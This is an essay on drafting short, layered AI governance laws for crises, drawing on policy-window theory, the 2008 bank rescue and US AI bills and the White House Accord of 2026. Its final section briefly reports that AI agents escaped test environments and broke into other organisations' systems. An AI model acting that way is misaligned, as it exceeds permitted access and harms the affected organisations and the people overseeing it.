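# Layered AI governance proposals: a short core for a crisis, with the detail added later

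## What a layered proposal is and why crises favour short texts

A layered proposal is a draft law or treaty that separates a short core from the detail. The core's few provisions fit on about a page and specify who must do what, who enforces it and when it takes effect. Separate parts supply the technical detail, the timing and the automatic consequences. This structure is meant to let a government adopt the core within days of a disaster and work out the rest over the following months or years. Voluntary commitments can be structured like a statute, so the idea is also relevant to texts like the White House Accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

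Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the scale of private investment make binding coordination close to impossible in ordinary times. They expect rapid progress, if it comes at all, to follow an AI-driven crisis such as a financial failure, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system. Officials have little time to read during a crisis, and technical rules about AI tend to be long and go out of date quickly. Layering is one attempt to address this, by offering a short core for the crisis and adding the detail later.

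### Policy windows

A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which a government can adopt measures it would normally reject or ignore. The idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* has over 30,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention, and an accident can push one of them to the front. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work up solutions, often with no particular problem at hand. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and the campaigns of interest groups. Major change becomes likely only when the three streams meet,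 meaning that officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution already exists and politicians have a motive to choose it.

The streams move at very different speeds, which matters to a drafter. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, whereas a viable solution to a large problem takes years or decades to develop. Once the window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful advocates therefore prepare the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

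The economist Milton Friedman made much the same observation in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, in a passage that *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the basic function of thinkers like himself was to keep alternatives alive "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

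Kingdon and Friedman both argue that the text has to exist beforehand, but neither was writing about length. A four-hundred-page bill written in advance would meet that requirement as well as a single page.

A shock alone does not open a policy window. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a disaster depends on whether the public was already interested in the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the disaster. The COVID-19 pandemic was large and urgent, but Chatham House concludes that it left few or no lasting international mechanisms, partly because governments disputed the origin of the virus and experts lost their authority. The most frequent windows may also be the least dramatic. Cairney points to a study of Canadian politics in which elections opened more windows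 than anything else.

A proposal can reach the agenda without being adopted. Signé describes how later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem meets a possible solution, and a decision window, in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether anything passes. One of these scholars, Øvald, argued in 2024 that the agenda window produces commitments rather than completed proposals. A layered proposal roughly follows that division, with the core as the commitment. But the core still has to pass through the decision window as binding text, so it has to be more than a slogan.

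### The edge of a short text, and its price

Cairney writes that policymakers can attend to only a tiny share of what they are responsible for, and that they rely on emotion, habit and familiarity to sort through the rest. More information can put them off. The person deciding is more likely to read a one-page text, and that person's opponents have fewer clauses to bargain over.

Some evidence suggests that longer texts take longer to negotiate. In *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU*, Hurka and Haag (2019) examined how the complexity of 889 European Commission proposals from 2009 to 2018 affected the time the EU's institutions took to finish with them. Size, measured by counting elements such as recitals, paragraphs and points, strongly delayed adoption, and the effect peaked after roughly two years. Cross-references, whether internal or to other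 EU laws, caused much less delay. Length therefore seems to slow legislators down more than legal intricacy does, which gives some support to moving material out of the text.

Brevity can also reduce objections to passing a law quickly. The House of Lords Constitution Committee in Britain normally dislikes fast-tracked legislation. But when it reported in February 2017 on the bill that authorised notice of withdrawal from the European Union, the bill's "brevity and simplicity" eased its usual concerns, according to Wired-Gov's *Fast-tracking of Brexit Bill should not set a precedent* (2017). The committee added that nobody should treat the case as a precedent for later constitutional bills.

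Hurka and Haag also found, however, that after about two years, proposals in simple language became harder to finish than proposals in complex language. They traced this to texts full of clauses that empower the Commission to make further rules later. Such clauses are repetitive, so they count as simple on a measure of word variety, but they cause conflict between the EU's institutions over who gets the power. This is awkward for layering, because a core that leaves the detail to an agency is this kind of text. The study covers ordinary lawmaking over months and years, so it is only indirect evidence about a week of panic. Still, legislators have a reason to be suspicious of layered proposals. Signé describes a tactic that researchers call sequential attention, in which advocates advance a plan in small steps so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see the whole. A layered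 proposal can look very much like this tactic, and sometimes may be an example of it.

Acting quickly produces crude rules. In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, Shipan and Volden compare two American responses to COVID-19. Statewide stay-at-home orders spread from one state to thirty-eight in just over two weeks in March and April 2020. Governors had little evidence on whether an order should cover everybody, only higher-risk areas or only some categories of worker, and they had no time to learn from each other. Mask mandates spread between April and August, slowly enough for states to watch the early adopters first, and several states that had opposed mandates reversed their position after seeing the results.

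British examples are less encouraging. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* recounts how policymakers twice in a row reacted quickly to events outside their control and chose solutions that did not resolve the problem. UK Parliament's *Committee criticise fast tracking of Parliamentary Standards Bill* (2009) records the Lords committee's complaint that the bill was "cobbled together" and came from a desire "simply to see something done".

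The damage in these cases came from haste, and longer texts written as quickly would have done damage too. Shortness causes a separate problem, because a one-page rule has no room for exceptions. The drafter writes either a blunt rule that covers the wrong people or a vague one that nobody can apply. Cairney gives a UK example of vagueness, in which ministers enthusiastically embraced "prevention" in public services but then had no specific way to deliver it.

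### The core and the four devices

Take a duty on AI developers to report serious incidents. An illustrative core, with invented numbers, might run:

> A company that trains a large AI model must report any serious incident to the Agency within 72 hours of learning of it. The Agency may fine a company that fails to report. The duty begins 30 days after this Act passes.

The core specifies who must do what, from when, and who enforces it. It deliberately leaves "large" and "serious" undefined. A core like this one comes with four devices.

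The one-page summary is what reaches a minister or a legislator's staff. It has no legal force. Ideally it repeats the core word for word, since a paraphrase may include commitments that are not in the legal text.

A framework law is a statute that sets aims, duties and powers and leaves the technical detail to later rules. Here it would let the Agency decide which incidents count as serious, what a report must contain and who may see it. The results are called delegated rules, which are binding rules that an agency or ministry makes under a power in a statute. The Agency might define "large" with a compute threshold, a legal limit based on the amount of computation used in training. Regulators measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The duty would then not apply to a university group with a small model.

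Staged obligations take effect in steps, by date, company size or type of system. The companies with the largest models could start reporting after 30 days and smaller ones after a year. Firms that only build products on another company's model could start even later, once the Agency has learned from the first reports what information it needs.

Default triggers are clauses that put a stated consequence into effect automatically. An event trigger applies when something specified happens. For example, if an incident kills someone, the company must suspend the system until the Agency has inspected it. A deadline default applies when a deadline is missed. If the Agency has not defined "serious incident" within 180 days, for example, a rough definition in the statute applies, which might cover any event that causes a death or in which an AI system breaks into outside computers. Bank regulation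 already contains event triggers. Chatham House notes that since the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators have scored the banks that matter most to the global system, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision, planning requirements and a capital surcharge.

A module is a self-contained part of a proposal that legislators can adopt, drop or switch on without rewriting the rest. Protection for employees who report incidents could be one. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the reporting duty might lapse after five years. Sunset clauses are meant to prevent lock-in, which is when a rule stays in force after its reasons have gone or people know of a better rule. For example, a compute threshold could still determine who must report years after much smaller models have become able to do the same harm.

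### Two recent statements of the idea

The March 2026 paper by Wilkinson and colleagues comes closest to practical instructions. It recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which states negotiate or draft in advance and keep ready for a crisis. The model is a US-led draft on refrigerant gases that existed years before governments were willing to adopt the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Chatham House sets three conditions for such an agreement to work.

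The agreement needs a fixed core architecture, by which the paper means its scope and function. From the earliest draft, states should agree on the key obligations, the technical and political language, the means of implementation and, in general terms, how to handle compliance and enforcement. The agreement also needs modules that officials can easily tailor after adoption to the sector and actors involved in the crisis, and ideally a mechanism for later amendment. Finally, those who implement it must be ready to use existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones, because in the paper's case studies crises sped up existing mechanisms and rarely created any from scratch.

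To make early drafting easier, Chatham House would let states put off the complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until the phase of approval and entry into force. That would probably help, but if the crisis arrives first, negotiators will face those questions during the emergency or after it. The same paper warns that opportunities for agreement pass as attention shifts and interests become entrenched again.

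In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, Gab Sherman (2026) calls for proposals "short enough to anchor a negotiation and technically credible enough to survive scrutiny", and urges American advocates to circulate them widely enough that congressional staff have seen them before the problem becomes urgent. Sherman's model for brevity is the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 bank rescue. It passed within days, and by Sherman's account a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier set the terms of the negotiation.

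Sherman's other two cases give less support to the argument for short texts. The cyber incident reporting law of 2022 drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, surveillance proposals that had previously lacked political will became the main part of the PATRIOT Act. All three cases involved preparation, but Sherman concedes that the legislation in each also came out of relationships inside government. That should worry an outside group that has a good one-page text but no such relationships.

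The two statements complement each other. Chatham House wants a fixed core with adjustable parts, but none of its three conditions concerns length. Sherman wants a text that is both short and technically credible, but doesn't explain how one document can be both. Layering offers a way to do this, with a short core as the basis for negotiation and the technical detail in separate parts.

### Two claims to test

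One of the two claims behind layering is that it keeps the advantage short texts have in a crisis. The claim would be weaker if long bills had passed as fast as short ones because they were already drafted, since length would then matter little. It would also be weaker if legislators refused to vote on a core until they had seen the detail, or spent the time saved fighting over the agency's powers. A core also loses the advantage if it grows to ordinary length in the legislature.

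The other claim is that layering keeps crude rules from becoming permanent. The clearest evidence against it would be agencies never writing the detail, which would leave a page written in the worst week of a crisis as the whole of the law. Other evidence would be legislators postponing later stages until everyone has forgotten them, leaving stopgap definitions in force for a decade, or renewing sunset clauses without a review. A less obvious test is whether legislatures repair hurried laws that have no layers just as often, through ordinary amendment. If they do, layering is not what prevents lock-in.

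## Writing the one-page core

A drafter who wants a one-page proposal can either put a one-page summary on top of a full-length bill or write a bill that is itself one page long. A minister may find both equally easy to read, but only the one-page bill shortens the text that legislators vote on and courts apply. A summary leaves the full bill just as long and as slow to pass, and a legislator who agreed to the summary may still object to something in the bill.

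A bill that really is short has a different problem. Somebody has to decide later whatever the page leaves out, and in practice that is usually an official. Short binding texts therefore tend to hand out a lot of discretion, and legislators know it. (A voluntary text largely escapes this difficulty, which may be one reason the White House Accord needs only 308 words.)

### What has to be on the page

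The core in the previous section made any company that trains a "large" AI model report "serious" incidents to "the Agency" within 72 hours. That wording is good enough to start a negotiation, but it would be nearly useless as the whole law, because no company could tell whether the duty applied to it or whom to notify. Because the later layers may never be added, the drafter has to consider what each line would do without them.

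A company should be able to work out for itself whether the law covers it. That usually requires a numerical threshold, such as an amount spent on training, and hurried drafters tend to borrow one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested banning lethal autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams, which would rule out swarms of small anti-personnel drones but allow weapons that attack tanks. The figure seems to come from an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets. It may be roughly right for drones too, but a manufacturer could presumably build a 450-gram drone that is just as lethal.

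The duty works best as a single act that an outsider can check. The Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 required export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of passage. The method was unclear, but the duty and the date fit in a sentence, and manufacturers would have known what to start working on. Compulsory insurance is harder to state briefly. A co-founder of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that drafted model AI legislation, strongly favoured making developers of the most advanced models carry a minimum amount. CAIP never settled the minimum, and the deductible, the harms to cover and the exclusions were also undecided. Without those details, requiring developers to carry "adequate insurance" would impose no specific obligation. The insurance requirement belongs in a module until someone has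 done the actuarial work.

CAIP found it hard to name the enforcer in its model bill. One of the most common questions about the bill was which Cabinet department would run the proposed new office. CAIP's staff had to study how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. They learned early on that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within Commerce, was not a regulator and did not want to host any enforcement. They learned this from NIST employees, since academic papers rarely cover what an agency wants. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. A white paper can just say "an appropriate agency", but if a short bill does the same, lawmakers will have to argue over the agency during the crisis.

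The start date should count from passage, because a text written for a crisis may wait years for one. It also shouldn't depend on the agency's rules, or the agency could postpone the duty indefinitely by writing nothing. For the same reason the core needs working definitions of its own, which later rules can replace. With these choices made, it might read as follows (the numbers are again invented):

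> A company that has spent more than $100 million training an AI model must report to the Secretary of Commerce any incident in which one of its AI systems causes a death or breaks into another organisation's computers. It must report within 72 hours of learning of the incident. The Secretary may fine a company up to $1 million for each day a report is late. The duty begins 30 days after this Act passes. The Secretary may change the spending figure and the list of incidents by rule. Until then, the figure and the list in this Act apply.

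This is still only about a hundred words. Agency rulemaking can improve the definitions, but the duty applies even if the agency never writes a rule. The drawback is that a badly chosen figure could stay in force for years. Before finalizing the wording, a drafter should ask whether the legislature would accept this paragraph as the entire law for, say, five years.

### The Treasury's three pages

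Sherman's model for a short crisis text is the 2008 bank rescue, which several participants have described in detail. Much of the detail comes from *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel 2009). Swagel was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy and wrote the paper within months of leaving. American banks held huge amounts of mortgage-related assets that hardly anyone would buy, so investors could not tell which banks were sound. Swagel recalls that on September 17, two days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson gave his staff three principles: markets should readily understand any measure, the action should be overwhelming, and Congress should explicitly endorse it.

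The text went to Congress three days later. The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) had twelve sections on three pages, and the Act's short title was left blank. It let the Secretary buy mortgage-related assets from any financial institution with headquarters in the United States, on whatever terms he chose, up to $700 billion "outstanding at any one time". He could have spent more in total by selling some assets and buying others. He could also hire staff, sign contracts without regard to public contracting law and define terms by regulation. He had to report to Congress within three months of first using the power and twice a year after that. The power to buy ended after two years. Section 8, a single sentence, barred every court and administrative agency from reviewing his decisions.

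The draft contained most of the elements of a core, but it gave the government a power and placed no duty on anyone outside it, so no bank had to sell. This made the draft much easier to keep short, because the Secretary could settle the details deal by deal, whereas a company under a legal duty needs to know beforehand what the duty is. The draft is therefore a better precedent for an AI text that lets an official suspend a dangerous system than for one that regulates developers.

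The draft's shortness drew criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* described a "spare 2 1/2-page document" and called the Secretary's freedom to act unilaterally its most distinctive and potentially most controversial feature. JURIST's *Senate Democrats fault lack of judicial review in Bush financial rescue proposal* (2008) reports that on the Monday, Senate Democrats questioned whether the plan was constitutional and introduced their own version, which allowed court review. Swagel writes that the Treasury meant the draft only as a starting point, and in retrospect he considers its sparseness "a communications mistake". Readers could easily take the lack of safeguards in such a short text as a decision to have none.

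Three other Treasury officials, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that negotiators reached agreement with the leaders of both parties late on Saturday, September 27. On Monday the House rejected the resulting bill by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent, a loss of more than $1 trillion. The Senate then passed an amended version, and the House approved it on October 3 by 263 to 171. The president signed it the same day, thirteen days after the Treasury had sent its three pages. Neither chamber voted on those pages. The bill that the House defeated was already much longer, and the Act, with a set of tax provisions attached, ran to well over a hundred pages.

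Swagel says the core was the same in both. Legal summaries from CCH and Mondaq (*The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, 2008) show how much Congress added around it.

| | Treasury draft, September 20 | Act, October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $700 billion, all at once | $700 billion in stages: $250 billion at once, $100 billion more on request, and the rest only after going back to Congress |
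| What the Treasury may buy | Mortgage-related assets | The same, plus any other financial instrument the Secretary considers necessary for market stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman |
| Conditions for firms | Whatever the Secretary decides | Limits on executive pay, warrants (rights to buy shares) for the government, and no resale to the Treasury at a profit |
| Court review | None | Courts may set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions |
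| Oversight | Reports to Congress | Reports, the Government Accountability Office, a special inspector general and a congressional panel |
| End of the power to buy | Two years after passage | December 31, 2009, unless the Treasury extends it |
| Federal debt limit | $11.315 trillion | $11.315 trillion |

The wording of the mortgage definition survived almost intact, but the most important addition in practice was a second definition that widened the Secretary's power. *TARP Implementation* notes that the original three pages covered only mortgage-related assets. The Congressional Research Service described the same limit in a revised draft that circulated a day later, so the broader wording must have come from the negotiations.

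The Treasury needed a broader definition almost immediately. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and officials learned that they probably could not run even small test auctions before December. Buying shares in the banks was simpler and supported more lending for the same money. Jester and colleagues estimate that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending. On October 13, ten days after the vote, the Treasury presented the banks with a $250 billion programme to buy their shares. Bank shares do not fit the definition in the three-page draft, so if Congress had passed that draft unchanged, the Treasury would probably have had $700 billion and no authority to spend it on them.

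*The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018) argues that legislators should draw emergency powers broadly, because every crisis is different, and should do so beforehand, because adding powers during a crisis is typically too late. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt were general counsel at the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis. Their argument suggests that a core giving an official emergency powers over AI should be broad about what the official may do and exact about who can check it. The Treasury's draft allowed only a narrow set of means and included almost no provisions for checks.

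The case gives mixed support to the claim that layering keeps the advantage of short texts. The three-page text set the terms of the negotiation, and its sum of money and basic mechanism survived. But the legislature expanded it to ordinary length and still passed it within two weeks, apparently more because markets were falling than because the original was short.

### How old the text was

The participants' accounts support only a weaker version of Sherman's claim that the Treasury had drafted the proposal months earlier. Jester and colleagues say that Paulson asked his staff in February 2008 to explore options with the Federal Reserve. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in mid-March, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo that went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, named after the plan, they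 and Paulson took the memo to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in April.

The memo gave officials four options: buy the bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee. Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a fund of $500 billion. None of these accounts mentions a draft bill in the spring. The September text contains one of the four options and a different sum. It also covers only assets issued on or before September 17, 2008, a date nobody could have picked in April. Some of the wording may have existed earlier, but the Treasury seems to have put the bill together within a few days. The memo itself was written after the crisis began, since credit markets had been in trouble since August 2007.

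So the Treasury had the options months ahead but wrote the text only days before it was needed. Kingdon warns that it is too late to start from scratch once the window opens, which applies more to the options than to the wording. An advocate with limited time should probably settle the hard choices first, such as which department hosts the office, and polish the clauses afterwards. Congress's Office of Legislative Counsel can tidy the drafting, but an outside group still has good reason to bring a finished text because it can't count on government lawyers to write one over a weekend.

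The Treasury also had a reason to keep its plan quiet that most AI advocates don't have. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, Paulson says there was no chance Congress would have granted the powers earlier, and that asking and failing would have caused the disaster he wanted to avoid. A public request for a bank rescue can start a run on the banks. Proposing AI incident reports carries no such danger, so advocates can show their proposal to congressional staff years in advance and find out which clause will cause the outcry.

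### Whether a short briefing changes what officials adopt

Some of the best experimental evidence on briefing politicians comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study of Brazilian mayors. The researchers worked with the national confederation of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind taxpayers to pay on time. An instructor described the letters, explained what earlier trials had found and handed out a printed policy brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned municipal officials and asked whether their municipality sent reminders.

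About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7 percent in the control group. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the effect of the invitation itself is only about four points.

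This is a respectable result for 45 minutes, but the policy was an easy one. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, few people oppose them, and a mayor's office can start sending them without a vote in a divided legislature. The trial also had no group that received a long document, so it can't show whether brevity helped. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. They also emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had not attended, and relatively few clicked on it, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to send a one-page text to strangers.

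In a companion experiment on beliefs, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Most then moved their estimates towards the study's finding, but about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave larger studies more weight, but less than the difference in sample size seemed to justify. Hjort and colleagues also cite work by Vivalt and Coville, who found that policymakers react too little to the width of confidence intervals and respond more to good news than to bad. Officials may therefore trust a confidently written page more than its evidence deserves, which helps its advocates but leads to worse rules.

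How far this carries over to a crisis is largely guesswork. Officials who urgently want an answer should be easier to reach than mayors at a convention with other sessions to attend. But a national AI law needs a majority and has well-funded opponents. In September 2008, Paulson and Bernanke argued for a simple request to Congress in person, yet the House still voted the bill down the first time. Who presents the proposal probably matters in both settings. An organisation the mayors already trusted backed the Brazilian session, and a presentation by an unknown group might have had a smaller effect.

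A legislator can introduce a finished text as it stands, unlike a briefing. In the United States, an advocate can offer one to state legislatures as well as to Congress. Liability for harm caused by AI, for example, is mostly governed by state law, so a thorough reform would need wording for each of the fifty states. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would have made minor changes to these rules, and a few other state legislatures have considered changes of their own. Offering the same model bill in many states would save drafting, but it could also spread mistakes. For example, a dozen states might enact a badly chosen spending figure before anyone has tested it.

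## Which AI proposals the United States adopted after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments, and some entered other organisations' systems. Company leaders then suggested slowing or regulating the technology. A Reuters/Ipsos survey published on September 22 found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms had done too little to prevent major damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

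At least eight federal proposals were circulating that autumn. The only one adopted, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is very short. But it is also the only one without legal force, and a short bill that would have bound AI companies had failed thirteen days earlier.

| Proposal | Size | Legal force | Whose consent it needed | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | 308 words, plus signatures | None | The president and each company that signed | Signed September 29 |
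| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | One main duty, to build an off switch | Binding | Every senator on the fast route, then the House and the president | Senator Paul blocked it on September 16 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | A board, and 45 days' access to models before release | Binding | Both chambers and the president | Senator Cruz blocked it on September 29 |
| AI Kill Switch bill (Lieu) | A shutdown measure | Binding | Both chambers and the president | Not enacted |
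| Safety bill (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Broader safety rules | Binding | Both chambers and the president | Not enacted |
| Hacking law amendment (Hawley and Murphy) | An extension of a 1986 statute | Binding | Both chambers and the president | Not enacted |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders) | One prohibition | Binding | Both chambers and the president | Not enacted |
| Bipartisan draft (Cruz and Klobuchar) | Still under negotiation | Binding | Negotiators from both parties, then as above | Stalled by September 29 |

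For the bills, the size column shows the main demand. This is only a rough guide to a bill's length, since a single duty can need several pages of definitions.

### The off switch that one senator stopped

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, reasoned much like someone who writes a one-page core. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after. He thought his own idea was the only one Congress could manage soon. His bill would have required AI companies to build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models (shutdown requirements are a type of trigger). The companies would have controlled the switch, which should have reassured anyone worried about giving the government that power.

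Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy planned to introduce the bill on Wednesday, September 16. That day he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committee work, debate and a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks it, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before anyone understood the technology, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. His objection was not about the bill's length. The conservative site Townhall took Paul's side in Bolt (2026), *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

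A layered proposal is supposed to meet Paul's objection by leaving the detail until an agency understands more. That might persuade a senator who accepts the aim and worries about mistakes. It probably would not persuade one who thinks Congress should leave the technology alone for now, because that senator would see the core as the start of broader regulation. The two kinds of senator are hard to tell apart because both say that Congress does not yet know enough.

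The bill's failure also doesn't show how much support it had, because a single objection blocks unanimous consent. If each of Kennedy's 99 colleagues independently had a 2 percent chance of objecting, the bill would get through only about one time in seven, even though nearly all of them were willing to let it pass. Senators don't decide independently, so the real odds could be better or worse, but unanimous consent is very hard to get for any bill that regulates a large industry. Kennedy's bill never reached the ordinary process, in which 60 of 100 senators must vote to end debate and a simple majority must then vote for the bill.

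The bill's short length seems to have helped it reach the Senate floor. Kennedy could ask for a decision on the day he introduced it, while the senators working on a broader bipartisan bill still had no agreed text two weeks later. In the terms from the first section, the bill got through the agenda window quickly but stopped at the decision window.

### Bills that asked for more

The bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have required access to AI models for 45 days before their release. This would burden a developer much more than installing a switch that it controls, because a rival could launch during those weeks. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on September 29. Kennedy's fairly undemanding bill met the same obstacle within two weeks of Warner's, which suggests that cutting Warner's bill down to the size of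 Kennedy's wouldn't have saved it.

Cruz was also negotiating a bill of his own with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Early on September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the period between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Cruz said he wanted to go ahead, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The report appeared hours before the companies signed the Accord, so the Accord can't have caused the stall, though it may have made the talks harder to restart.

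Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. A ban could in principle be written in one sentence, but it would still need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply, and simple wording would not reduce opposition from people who want the technology built. Stanciuc wrote that senators expected none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills to advance.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had an AI Kill Switch bill in the House. Even if the House had passed it, the bill would still have needed approval from the Senate, where Paul had just objected to a company-controlled switch.

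Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored two bills, each with a Connecticut Democrat. His bill with Richard Blumenthal was a general safety bill. The one with Chris Murphy was narrower and would have extended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law of 1986, to people who operate AI agents. Hawley and Blumenthal had also sponsored a bill in 2025 that would have required developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and fined those who refused at least $1 million a day.

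The narrow bill deserves a drafter's attention. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), the hacking law requires proof of human intent, which is difficult to show when an agent acted on its own. OpenAI's agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health website, yet as of mid-October nobody had filed criminal charges. An amendment can be short because it needs no new office and can rely on existing prosecutors, courts and penalties. This follows Chatham House's advice to use existing enforcement bodies. The drawback is that the law would still apply only after a break-in.

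The disagreements only partly followed party lines. Kennedy and Paul are both Republicans, and Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation but that lawmakers differed widely within each party. A sponsor therefore could not pass a bill by winning over one party's leadership.

### What the companies signed

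The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Its popular name uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company is listed as xAI in some reports and SpaceX in others. The text fits on one page, and a second page holds the signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

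The Accord's main content is four "layers of controls and audits", which are checks stacked inside a company. The word "layers" therefore has a different meaning here than in "layered proposal". The Accord still resembles a layered proposal because it left the dates and standards for later.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date added in December | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
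| 1 | Run internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, and on unintended hacking | Minimum standards due January 31, 2027 | Very little without access to the company |
| 2 | Empower an internal team to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 | That the team exists |
| 3 | Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator | December 31, 2026 | Who the auditor is, if the company says so |
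| 4 | Have an independent committee of the board oversee the other layers | None reported | Who sits on the committee, if the company says so |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. On legislation, they accepted only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The Accord is short partly because it applies only to the developers that signed it. Unlike a statute, it needs no threshold to determine who is covered, and it can leave "frontier" undefined. An outsider could check whether a developer has appointed an auditor and a board committee, but whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of judgment. The signed text sets no start date and assigns no official to enforce it.

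It also leaves out government review of the most advanced models before launch. White House officials had met AI companies weeks earlier, in early August, to discuss a framework for such reviews, and the participants had no plans to publish the details, as *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described the resentment among smaller developers, who can hardly prepare for rules they haven't seen.

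A private framework may still exist alongside the Accord, but in the public text the companies' own auditors do the outside checking and the government reviews nothing. Any short text that comes out of longer talks can leave out the demands that were hardest to agree on, and someone who reads only the final version can't tell.

### The dates that came later

The voluntary pledge now has some deadlines. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), the White House announced on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

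The companies agreed to the dates 65 days after the Accord was signed. If they meet those dates, the teams and auditors will be in place 93 days after the signing and the standards will exist after 124. In this respect the Accord worked as layering is meant to, because a short text came first and part of the missing detail followed while people were still paying attention. A statute's first regulations very rarely appear that quickly. But both the Accord and the dates were voluntary, and six companies and a task force can settle a date much more easily than an agency that has to consult the public.

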